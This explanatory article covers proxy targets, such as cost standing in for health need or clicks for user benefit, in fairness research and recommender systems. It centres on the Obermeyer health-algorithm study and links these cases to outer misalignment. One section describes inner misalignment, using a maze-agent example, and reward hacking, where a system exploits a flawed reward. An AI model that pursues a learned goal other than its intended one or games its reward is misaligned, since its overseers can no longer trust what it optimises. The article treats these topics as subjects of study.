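# Proxy Targets in Algorithmic Fairness and Recommender Systems, and Their Relation to Outer Misalignment

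## What proxy targets and outer misalignment are

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that a machine-learning system predicts or maximizes in place of something its designers care about but cannot easily measure. For instance, American health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed extra care, and many used software that predicted how much each patient would cost. A social media company may want to show people posts they will be glad to have seen, but use software that predicts which posts they will click. Such software can be very accurate and still do harm because it predicts the wrong quantity. These failures have been documented by researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and by critics of recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what people see in a feed, a shop or a video service. AI alignment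 researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, call a closely related failure outer misalignment.

### Labels, scores and objectives

Predictive software usually comes out of supervised learning. A developer gathers past cases. Each case has features, which are the facts on hand at the time of prediction, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For a hospital patient the features might be age, diagnoses and earlier bills, and the label next year's bill. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs lie close to the labels. If case i has features xᵢ and label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ measures how far an output falls from a label, then training looks for the function f with the smallest average loss over the n cases:

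(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

When ℓ is the squared difference, the best possible f maps each set of features to the average label among people with those features. This calculation uses only features and labels, so a label that records the wrong thing is mathematically as good as one that records the right thing.

A recommender system adds a ranking step. As Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) explain in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, most such systems predict engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, and the standard approach scores an item by a linear combination of these behaviors. For a post the score might be

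w₁ · Pr(click) + w₂ · Pr(reply) + w₃ · Pr(share)

where supervised models supply the probabilities and the company picks the weights w. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Somebody therefore has to decide how many clicks a reply is worth, which Milli and colleagues treat as a hard problem in its own right.

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards instead of labels. The learner, such as a game-playing program, takes actions in an environment and receives rewards, and training changes it to increase its expected total reward, called the expected return. The rewards may come from a rule that programmers wrote or from a second model that imitates human ratings. Each of these systems has an objective, which is the quantity that training or ranking maximizes, or minimizes if it is a loss.

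### Target and proxy

The other half of the vocabulary comes from the social sciences, where a construct is something that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer. Psychologists infer intelligence from test answers, for example, and political scientists infer ideology from votes. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this usage to the study of automated decisions. Its examples of constructs include socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending. The target construct is the one the designer cares about, and a proxy is a measurable quantity used in its place. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status and works well enough for many people, but Jacobs and Wallach mention an artist with significant wealth and a low income, whose status would be underestimated.

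The designer values a target construct T, but developers fit the system to a proxy P or build it to maximize P. The harm comes from cases where P and T differ. A label, score, or reward can be a proxy, but it isn't always one. If a forecaster wants to predict rain and the labels record whether it rained, the labels record the target itself.

Designers use a proxy P instead of the target T mostly because they already have data on P. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a mathematical study of recommender systems, says companies rank by engagement because they rarely have data on how much users benefit. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a survey of commercial deployments, finds that companies use click-through rate, the share of displayed items that people click, for similar reasons of convenience. It also cites many reports that click-through rate captures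 business value poorly. Clicks can therefore be a poor proxy even when T is only the company's own profit.

Some gaps between P and T do little damage to a prediction. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with height. Repeated readings from a ruler scatter around the true figure, and their average settles on it. Heights that people report on dating websites behave differently, because both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles does not remove that error, and any comparison of men with women inherits it. The same holds for labels. Put P and T on one scale, and write E[P | x] for the average of P among people with features x. This is what the best squared-error model returns, and it splits into two parts:

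E[P | x] = E[T | x] + E[P − T | x]

If the errors cancel out at every x, the last term is zero and a model of P is as good as a model of T. If P is consistently too high or too low for some people, the model reproduces that error, and more data make it reproduce the error more precisely. Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with fresh labels, but those labels are also values of P, so the test doesn't reveal the error. Social scientists also ask about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists, who focus on predicting new cases, seldom ask about it.

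A proxy P is less reliable when a system maximizes it than when a system only predicts it. A system that maximizes P selects the cases where P is highest, and some of those are high for reasons unrelated to T. People sometimes reply to a post because it angers them, as Milli and colleagues note, so a feed that ranks by predicted replies will select for anger along with interest. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 in work on monetary policy, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI alignment, uses the term for optimization amplifying an existing error in the objective, and lists four mechanisms for it. In practice, predicting and maximizing overlap. A clinic that predicts costs and then enrolls the top few percent of patients also selects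 for high P. But the clinic does this only occasionally, while a feed does it at every refresh, with new posts from people who may have noticed what draws replies.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "outer alignment" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019). They use "base objective" for the criterion by which a training procedure chooses between possible models, such as the loss in supervised learning or the expected return in reinforcement learning. The outer alignment problem is how to make this criterion match what the programmers want the system to do. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the two, called "outer" because it lies between the machine-learning system and the humans outside it. In the notation above, the base objective is P and the intended goal is T.

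Hubinger and colleagues used the term mainly to contrast it with inner misalignment, the subject of their paper. A trained model may itself search for outputs that score well by some criterion, which training keeps because it did well on the training cases, not because a programmer wrote it. If that criterion differs from the base objective, the model is inner misaligned. In their example, a program learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, the program may head for the red objects, even though the reward was exactly what the programmers intended.

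If the programmers had instead rewarded the program for reaching anything red, because a color sensor is easier to build than a door detector, the program would still head for red objects. Its behavior would then fit its reward, but the reward would be wrong, which is outer misalignment. An observer who saw only the behavior could not tell the two cases apart. Using cost as a proxy for need, or clicks as a proxy for benefit, is also outer misalignment, because people chose the target.

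Later writers have changed the definition of outer alignment, and one change matters a good deal for recommender systems. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines outer alignment as a match between the base objective and human values. It credits this wording to Hubinger and colleagues, but their 2019 definition referred to the programmers' goal. If a company wants viewing time and builds a feed that maximizes it, the objective is aligned under the 2019 definition because it is what the makers intended, but the feed may be badly misaligned under the 2025 wording. Only the 2025 wording supports a critic who faults such a feed for its effects on users.

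Hubinger (2020) tightened the term in another direction in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*. Under this definition, an objective is outer aligned only if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has aims whose ideal pursuit would not lead to actions that people judge bad or dangerous. The definition depends less on how closely P resembles T than on what would happen if P were fully maximized, so a proxy could track its target well across all available data and still fail. Commenters objected that a model could achieve a perfect score on finite data by memorizing the answers. Hubinger considered it enough that the model do well on every input it ever receives, but conceded that outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept" where a reward has no clear meaning over the whole world.

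*Misaligned by Design* (2025), which takes pneumonia diagnosis as an example, uses the term external alignment. Its test is whether the loss function and the rule that turns a prediction into a decision together maximize the human's expected utility. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates outer alignment failure with "goal misspecification". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains goal misspecification as a case in which a model's goal is "an imperfect proxy for the intended goal", wording very close to that of the fairness literature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term specification gaming and applies it to flawed training data as well as flawed rewards. It also lists biased loan decisions among its examples of misalignment, but the only cause it suggests for them is that some part of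 the model responds to an applicant's protected status. It does not mention a badly chosen label as a possible cause.

### Three research communities

Algorithmic fairness is part of AI ethics research, which also covers accountability, transparency and the social harms of deployed systems. Its main venues are the conferences on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 1,775 papers in the two conferences' proceedings up to July 2025. Researchers typically study systems already in use in lending, medicine or the courts, and ask who is harmed by their errors. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms described in this literature to mismatches between a construct and the measure used for it.

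Critics of recommender systems form a looser group, with no conference of their own. Some of them build the systems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) draws on the experience of authors who work on large commercial recommenders and reports that most such systems optimize some form of engagement at their core. It adds that many also use other signals because engagement may or may not track value. Milli and colleagues tested their method on Twitter and published at FAccT. These critics share a concern for user welfare, meaning how well off users are by their own considered judgment, as distinct from what they click on.

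AI alignment is part of AI safety research, the effort to keep AI systems, especially highly capable ones, doing what people intend. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, it has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and its newest work often appears in preprints and blog posts. Hubinger, for example, published his 2020 definitions on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that superintelligent machines could end human existence. A later agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into technical problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward.

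The 2019 definition of outer alignment, Jacobs and Wallach's account of mismeasured constructs, and Milli and colleagues' case against optimizing engagement all appeared between June 2019 and August 2020. The communities may have recognized the problem independently or drawn on shared earlier work in economics and psychometrics. Some vocabulary did spread between them, since Milli and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach for the language of measurement. Ethics and safety researchers had much less contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,536 papers from the two fields and placed 95.4% of them in a category called "disengagement", though that category includes papers that never mention the other field. It is unclear why the fields stayed so far apart if both were studying systems that optimize the wrong quantity.

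## The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label involves software that American hospitals use to select patients for high-risk care management programs. These programs give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so hospitals and insurers buy software that scores patients, and they offer places to those with high scores. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

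Developers seldom let outsiders see how such products work, so most earlier studies of algorithmic bias could document a disparity but had to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the product's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, so they could show what caused the disparity.

### How the hospital used the score

Ideally, a hospital would give places in the program to the patients who would benefit most, but identifying them requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without it, which is hard. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Developers simplify it further by predicting cost instead of need, which insurance claims don't record. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer explained that cost is appealing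 because it condenses a patient's many needs into one number and many datasets already contain it in usable form.

The product took its inputs from one year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The study covers primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for enrollment in the program. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider whether the program would help.

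### Calibrated on cost but not on health

A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if people with the same score have the same average Y, whatever their group:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This can hold for one outcome and fail for another, so anyone who audits a score has to choose Y. The product did well when Y was next year's cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the scores against this label would have found little wrong. The product did badly when Y was health, because at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

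An invented example shows how both results can be true at once. Suppose that for each chronic condition, a hospital spends $2,500 a year on a White patient and $2,000 on a Black patient. If a White patient and a Black patient each have four conditions, the hospital will spend $10,000 on the White patient next year and $8,000 on the Black patient. The model predicts both figures exactly. The program takes everyone with a predicted cost of $9,000 or more, so it admits the White patient but not the equally sick Black patient.

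In this example, White patients with a score of $10,000 cost $10,000 and have four conditions. Black patients with the same score also cost $10,000 but have five conditions, because less is spent on them per condition. The model is perfectly calibrated on cost, yet the Black patients are sicker at the same score. More accurate cost predictions cannot close this gap, because every prediction is already exact.

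Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because the inputs include last year's bills, and the Black patient's bills were lower. If the developer kept only the diagnoses, the two patients would have identical inputs and therefore identical scores. With equal numbers of Black and White patients, the best prediction for anyone with four conditions would be the average, $9,000, and both patients would get a place. The new model would predict cost less accurately, but it would be fairer with respect to health.

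Obermeyer and colleagues found the same mechanism in the hospital's records. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 after the researchers controlled for which conditions the patients had. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The underspending was not visible in the raw averages, because Black patients in the sample had more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20) and cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

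All these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues draw possible explanations from earlier research. Poorer patients have more trouble reaching a clinic or taking time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust doctors less. In one randomized trial, Black patients took up more of the preventive care their doctor recommended when the doctor was also Black. Obermeyer and colleagues did not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

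A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, and like cost, it depends on patients seeing a doctor, who must diagnose a condition before it can be counted. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the count understates their illness and the true gap is wider than measured. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using clinical trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the blood pressure gap corresponds to a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

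*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same pattern in a national survey of medical spending, so it is not limited to one hospital. Among the people who spent the most, Black people spent slightly more than White people but were considerably sicker.

The program can also distort the label. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalyzed data from the hospital study and found that cost, as a proxy for illness, had substantially different error rates for patients inside and outside the program. This is probably because closer supervision leads to more care, which raises costs even if the patient is no sicker. Because the algorithm uses the previous year's costs as an input, enrollment may also raise a patient's next score.

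### What a different label would change

According to the study's abstract, correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports repeated this figure, which comes from a simulation rather than from training a new model on a better label. The researchers started with the patients above the 97th percentile. They looked for a White patient above the cutoff who was healthier than a Black patient below it, and swapped the two. They kept swapping until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

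A hospital could not reproduce that result with better software, because the swaps use patients' actual health in the year in question, which a model would have to predict. The swaps also run in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff never gets a place. The 46.5% figure therefore indicates how large the disparity was, not what a new label would achieve.

To find out what a new label would do, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. None of the models used race, and they differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

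| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Moving from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. In exchange, the group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. (The starting figure is 14.1% and not 17.7% because this cost model is a new one, which the researchers trained on the hospital's patients, whereas the manufacturer had used a national dataset.)

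All three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, and their predictions were highly correlated. Standard accuracy figures would therefore have given a developer little warning that the labels select such different patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the problem label choice bias. For models with scores R and R′ and a cutoff t that selects groups of similar size, they check whether

Pr(Black | R > t) = Pr(Black | R′ > t)

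An inequality shows that the choice of label matters for race, but which label is right depends on what the program is for.

Changing the label also differs from setting a quota, because it ranks all patients by the same measure of illness instead of equalizing selection rates. The Black share of selected patients rises because ranking by cost had placed many sick Black patients too low. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) warn that forcing equal selection rates can harm every group. In the lung cancer screening trial data they use, 74% of Black patients and 62% of White patients have a risk above the recommended threshold, so screening everyone at the White rate would leave out Black patients who stand to benefit. They treat the use of cost in place of need as a separate problem of bias in the target variable.

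Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was to be expected because the new label included a measure of health, but the test showed that the manufacturer could remove most of the gap without a new statistical technique and without dropping cost from the label.

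### Whether cost was a reasonable label

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice in some respects. A care management program exists partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most next year might offer the largest savings. The rest of the industry had made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used similar models.

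*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020), a review of the field, distinguishes developers who use cost as a proxy for future need from those who explicitly want to find expensive patients and reduce spending. If a hospital wants only to find expensive patients, cost is what the model should predict, so the label is correct, and it is unclear whether the model is misaligned.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" argues that care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in the emergency room or a hospital bed. A hospital that wants to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs. In the relabeling experiment, the top group accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs under the total-cost label and 21.5% under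 the avoidable-cost label, so total cost was a mediocre proxy even for the financial goal. The share was 18.2% under the chronic-conditions label, so selecting by illness instead of total cost would have given up almost none of the spending that the program might prevent. The experiment did not estimate treatment effects, so it does not show how much of the avoidable cost the program would have prevented.

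The manufacturer offered a different defense. The study did not name the company, but the Daily Herald reported in October 2019 that Optum, the services arm of UnitedHealth Group, had acknowledged that the software was its own. In a statement printed in Morse (2019), *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum welcomed the researchers' confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which the study had not disputed, but called their conclusions misleading. It said that hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, above all a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

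The safeguard that Optum pointed to did very little at the hospital where Obermeyer and colleagues had data on what doctors did with the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. A random draw from patients with the same scores would have been 18.3% Black, and the study could not distinguish the difference from chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The enrolled patients were also not noticeably sicker than a random draw. They accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for selection by predicted health. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the records omit, such as a patient's reluctance to take part, and enrollment also depended on administrative matters such as which clinic a patient attended.

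### What happened after 2019

In October 2019, PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was working with the researchers on a fix. The study describes an unpaid collaboration to build a better predictor of health for a future version of the product. No public record appears to show whether Optum released that version.

An investigation published in October 2020 by the health news outlet STAT found the same problem in several other algorithms used at hospitals across the country, according to a summary by the Health Policy Institute of Ohio, *Study healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (2020).

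Milliman, an actuarial firm that competes with Optum, reported that its own software did not have this racial bias. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two models that predict cost without using past cost as an input. In the top 3% of scores from one model, White Medicare patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped, but their data are a weak test of that idea. In the age-matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions, but Black patients cost more, at $978 a month compared with $915. These averages do not show the underspending that caused the bias at the academic hospital, so there may have been little bias for the design to remove. The test also counted only conditions that appeared in insurance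 claims, and Rode and Leida note that it would miss undiagnosed illnesses.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) provide better evidence on past costs in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They trained two models to predict cost, using the synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every program size, and it also selected more Black patients.

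They also proved a general condition under which adding a feature makes a model worse at predicting the target. Let X be the features already in the model and Z a further feature that enters the prediction linearly. Suppose that, given X, Z is correlated with the proxy P but is either uncorrelated with the target T or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Adding Z then makes the model better at predicting P and worse at predicting T. In the invented example above, last year's bill is such a feature, because among patients with the same diagnoses it predicts next year's bill but is unrelated to how sick they are.

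A developer who cannot change the label may therefore be able to reduce the damage by removing inputs. But the condition depends on how Z relates to T, and developers usually lack data on T. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring T for a small subset of people where that is possible. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) also supports using a small sample. It reports that applying a detection method called AEquity to 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels from the original experiment.

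Some of the study's authors went on to advise hospitals. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes an initiative that the business school's Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence founded in November 2019 under Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the authors. In 2021 it published a free playbook with steps for organizations to follow: list every algorithm they use, screen each for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, and make someone responsible for preventing new cases. Its staff report that when an algorithm goes wrong, they often find label choice bias.

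New York's insurance and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive within days of the study's publication, calling the results "unlawful in New York", whether intentional or not. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* (2019) reports that they told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. Neither department appears to have published an outcome. In December 2019, two senators asked federal agencies and five large health companies what they were doing about biased algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. California's attorney general sent a similar request to 30 hospitals and health systems in August 2022, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Initiates Novel Investigation Into Potential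 Health Care Algorithm Bias* (2022).

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a binding rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programs that receive federal money. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says such tools may assess a patient's health or determine eligibility for care, so the rule seems to cover care management scores. Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025. The American College of Radiology observed that by then the department had reorganized, changed its priorities and taken down several guides to compliance. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The section on decision tools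 remains in force, since it is not among the provisions that the department's Federal Register notice (2026) lists as voided.

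## Arrests, hiring decisions and other labels that mismeasure their target

Fairness researchers described the general problem behind the health-cost algorithm several years before the 2019 study. Most of their examples came from hiring, lending and criminal justice, where organizations rarely have a record of what they want to know. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but police data show arrests. An employer wants good workers, but its files show whom it hired and how managers rated them. Such labels can mismeasure their target in several ways, and correcting one kind of error often leaves the others in place.

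### Choosing what to predict

Before software can find "good" applicants for an employer, someone has to decide what counts as good and pick a recorded quantity to represent it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), an essay on American employment law that the California Law Review published in 2016, examines how algorithms can discriminate when nobody intends it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), prepared for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, lists defining the problem as the first step where this can happen. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a good employee, and each definition can affect protected groups differently.

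*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of a company that wants personable sales staff but settles for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor. If the company's managers have given men the better sales territories, men will have higher figures, and a model that predicts sales accurately will score men higher.

American law gives employers a fairly strong defense once they have chosen a label. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer may use a selection method that disadvantages a protected group if the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Evidence that the method predicts job performance helps show this, and it is usually available because developers build models to predict. Barocas and Selbst conclude that the law appears to permit such models even when the correlations they find reflect past prejudice.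 A plaintiff can still argue that the label has too little to do with the job, or that another label would serve the employer as well and do less harm.

Barocas and Selbst also use "proxy" for an input that reveals group membership. The company Evolv found that the distance between an employee's home and workplace was one of the best predictors of quitting. It left distance out because neighborhoods are racially segregated, so distance can correlate with race. The label, whether the employee quit, may have been accurate. Removing such an input does not fix a bad label, just as leaving out race did not fix the cost label.

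Organizations often choose a label gradually. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes this process at CarCorp, its pseudonym for a subsidiary of a large American e-commerce company. The paper draws on six months that one of its authors spent on the parent company's data science team in 2017. CarCorp collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car, and sells these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

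The business team decided that a good lead was one that a dealer could finance. Dealers have different rules, so the task became matching each person with a dealer likely to approve them. But few dealers shared their approval decisions with CarCorp. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence approval, but the law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Because suppliers had drawn the ranges differently, the analysts simplified the task again. They decided that the model would predict whether a person's score was above 500, since market research suggested that approval was much more likely above that score. The label was now a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was a proxy for whether the lead could get financing, which was a proxy for the lead's quality.

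Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but together they changed what the project would do for borrowers. Someone with a score of 450 could have been a good lead for the right dealer under the matching plan, but was a bad lead for every dealer under the final one. Passi and Barocas report that teams seldom discuss such consequences explicitly when they choose a label. CarCorp halted the project after about two months because many leads had scores between 476 and 525, a range that straddled the cutoff, and the models were barely better than chance at separating them. With better data, the company might well have used the model.

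Even the choice between a numeric and a yes-or-no label can matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) cites a study of tax audits in which the algorithm selected very different people depending on whether it predicted the amount of misreported tax or only whether that amount passed a threshold. Suppose one taxpayer has a 10% chance of having underpaid by $100,000 and another has a 90% chance of having underpaid by $2,000. A model that predicts the amount underpaid ranks the first taxpayer higher, with an expected $10,000 against $1,800. A model that predicts whether someone underpaid by more than $1,000 ranks the second higher, at 90% against 10%.

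### Past decisions as a record of merit

Past human decisions are often the most convenient label. St George's, a medical school in London, modeled a program to help select applicants on its earlier admissions decisions. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, the program agreed with the staff's decisions 90% to 95% of the time, which made it a success by the usual standard of accuracy. But the staff had discriminated, and the program learned to do the same. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, recounts that the school withdrew it after it had learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Coston also cites Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which penalized applications from women's colleges.

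Here T is how well an applicant would do and P is whether an earlier committee said yes. A model of P predicts what the committee would do. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst make the same point about performance reviews: if managers rated disabled employees lower for equally good work, a computer could not detect from the records that the ratings were wrong.

A label can also be too broad. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted software to find fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. The department therefore labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which lumps honest mistakes together with fraud. According to Coston, independent investigations later found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some age and disability groups. The broad label would produce this pattern if people with complicated circumstances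 made more honest mistakes on their forms, though it may not be the whole explanation.

### Arrests and unequal measurement

An arrest is a more objective event than a manager's rating, but it depends on what police do as well as on what the arrested person did. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some neighborhoods get more police attention than others. Suppose, for simplicity, that police never arrest an innocent person, and let c be the share of offenders in a group whom they arrest. Then for each group

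Pr(arrest) = c · Pr(offense)

Arrest records show what share of a group was arrested, but not what share offended or how many of the offenders were caught. If police arrest 10% of a group, 20% could have offended and half been caught, or 10% could have offended and all been caught. Collecting more arrest records would not show which is true.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 offenders, and police arrest 100 of the offenders in the first group and 50 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate the first group as twice as risky, even though both groups offend at the same rate. This measurement error depends on the group, so it distorts comparisons much more than an error that affects everyone equally. If police caught half of the offenders in both groups, the scores would all be too low but would still rank people correctly.

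How unequally arrests measure offending across groups is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between crimes. Passi and Barocas describe arrests as a racially biased record of crime. Coston cites a 2021 study of violent crime in which Fogliato and colleagues question whether arrest is an equally valid measure of offending across racial groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who later co-wrote the health-cost study, raised the same problem for medical data in 2017, because recorded diagnoses depend on access to a doctor as well as on illness.

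### Outcomes seen only for people selected earlier

Sometimes the label is accurate but exists only for people whom an earlier decision maker selected, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A bank learns whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Courts can observe whether a released defendant is arrested again, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released.

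The missing cases would matter less if past decision makers had chosen people at random. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 50 whose relatives come to court and promise to supervise them, and five of these defendants (10%) are arrested again. The judge detains the other 50, 25 of whom would have been arrested again if released. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for anyone with this file, because the file does not mention the relatives. If the court relied on the model and released everyone, 30 of the 100 would be arrested again instead of the predicted 10.

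*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides this problem into three parts. Outcomes are missing for some people, past decisions determined who those people were, and the decision makers used information that the data omit. The third, called confounding, is the hardest to correct. A statistician can often adjust for past decisions that depended on what was in the file, but not for decisions that depended on relatives whom nobody recorded. If past decision makers were harsher toward one group, the data will contain fewer outcomes for that group. Models trained to predict arrests do perform worse for groups that courts denied bail more often.

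Guerdan and colleagues separate selective labels from a related problem, in which a decision changes the outcome itself. Suppose a school tutors its weakest students and most of them then pass. A model trained on these records may predict that such students are at low risk of failing, and a school that followed the model would stop tutoring the students whom tutoring had helped. The school needs to predict how each student would do without a tutor, but nobody observed that outcome for the students who had one.

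### Predictions that change the data

An organization's later actions can also affect the label. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that uses one model to approve loans and an older one to set interest rates. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. If the older model sets higher rates for one group, people in that group will default more often, and the next approval model will learn to treat them as bad risks.

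Predictive policing, the use of software to decide where officers patrol, is the standard example of such a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac (2016) and Ensign and colleagues have studied it. In a hypothetical example, two districts, East and West, each have 100 crimes a week. Each of the ten police patrols records five crimes a week wherever it goes, and no other crimes enter the data. For historical reasons, East has had six patrols and West four, so the records show 30 crimes a week in East and 20 in West.

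The police department now buys software that predicts how many crimes officers will record in each district, and divides its patrols in proportion. East gets six patrols and again records 30 crimes, while West gets four and records 20. The software's predictions of recorded crime are exactly right every week, but they never become a better measure of how much crime each district has.
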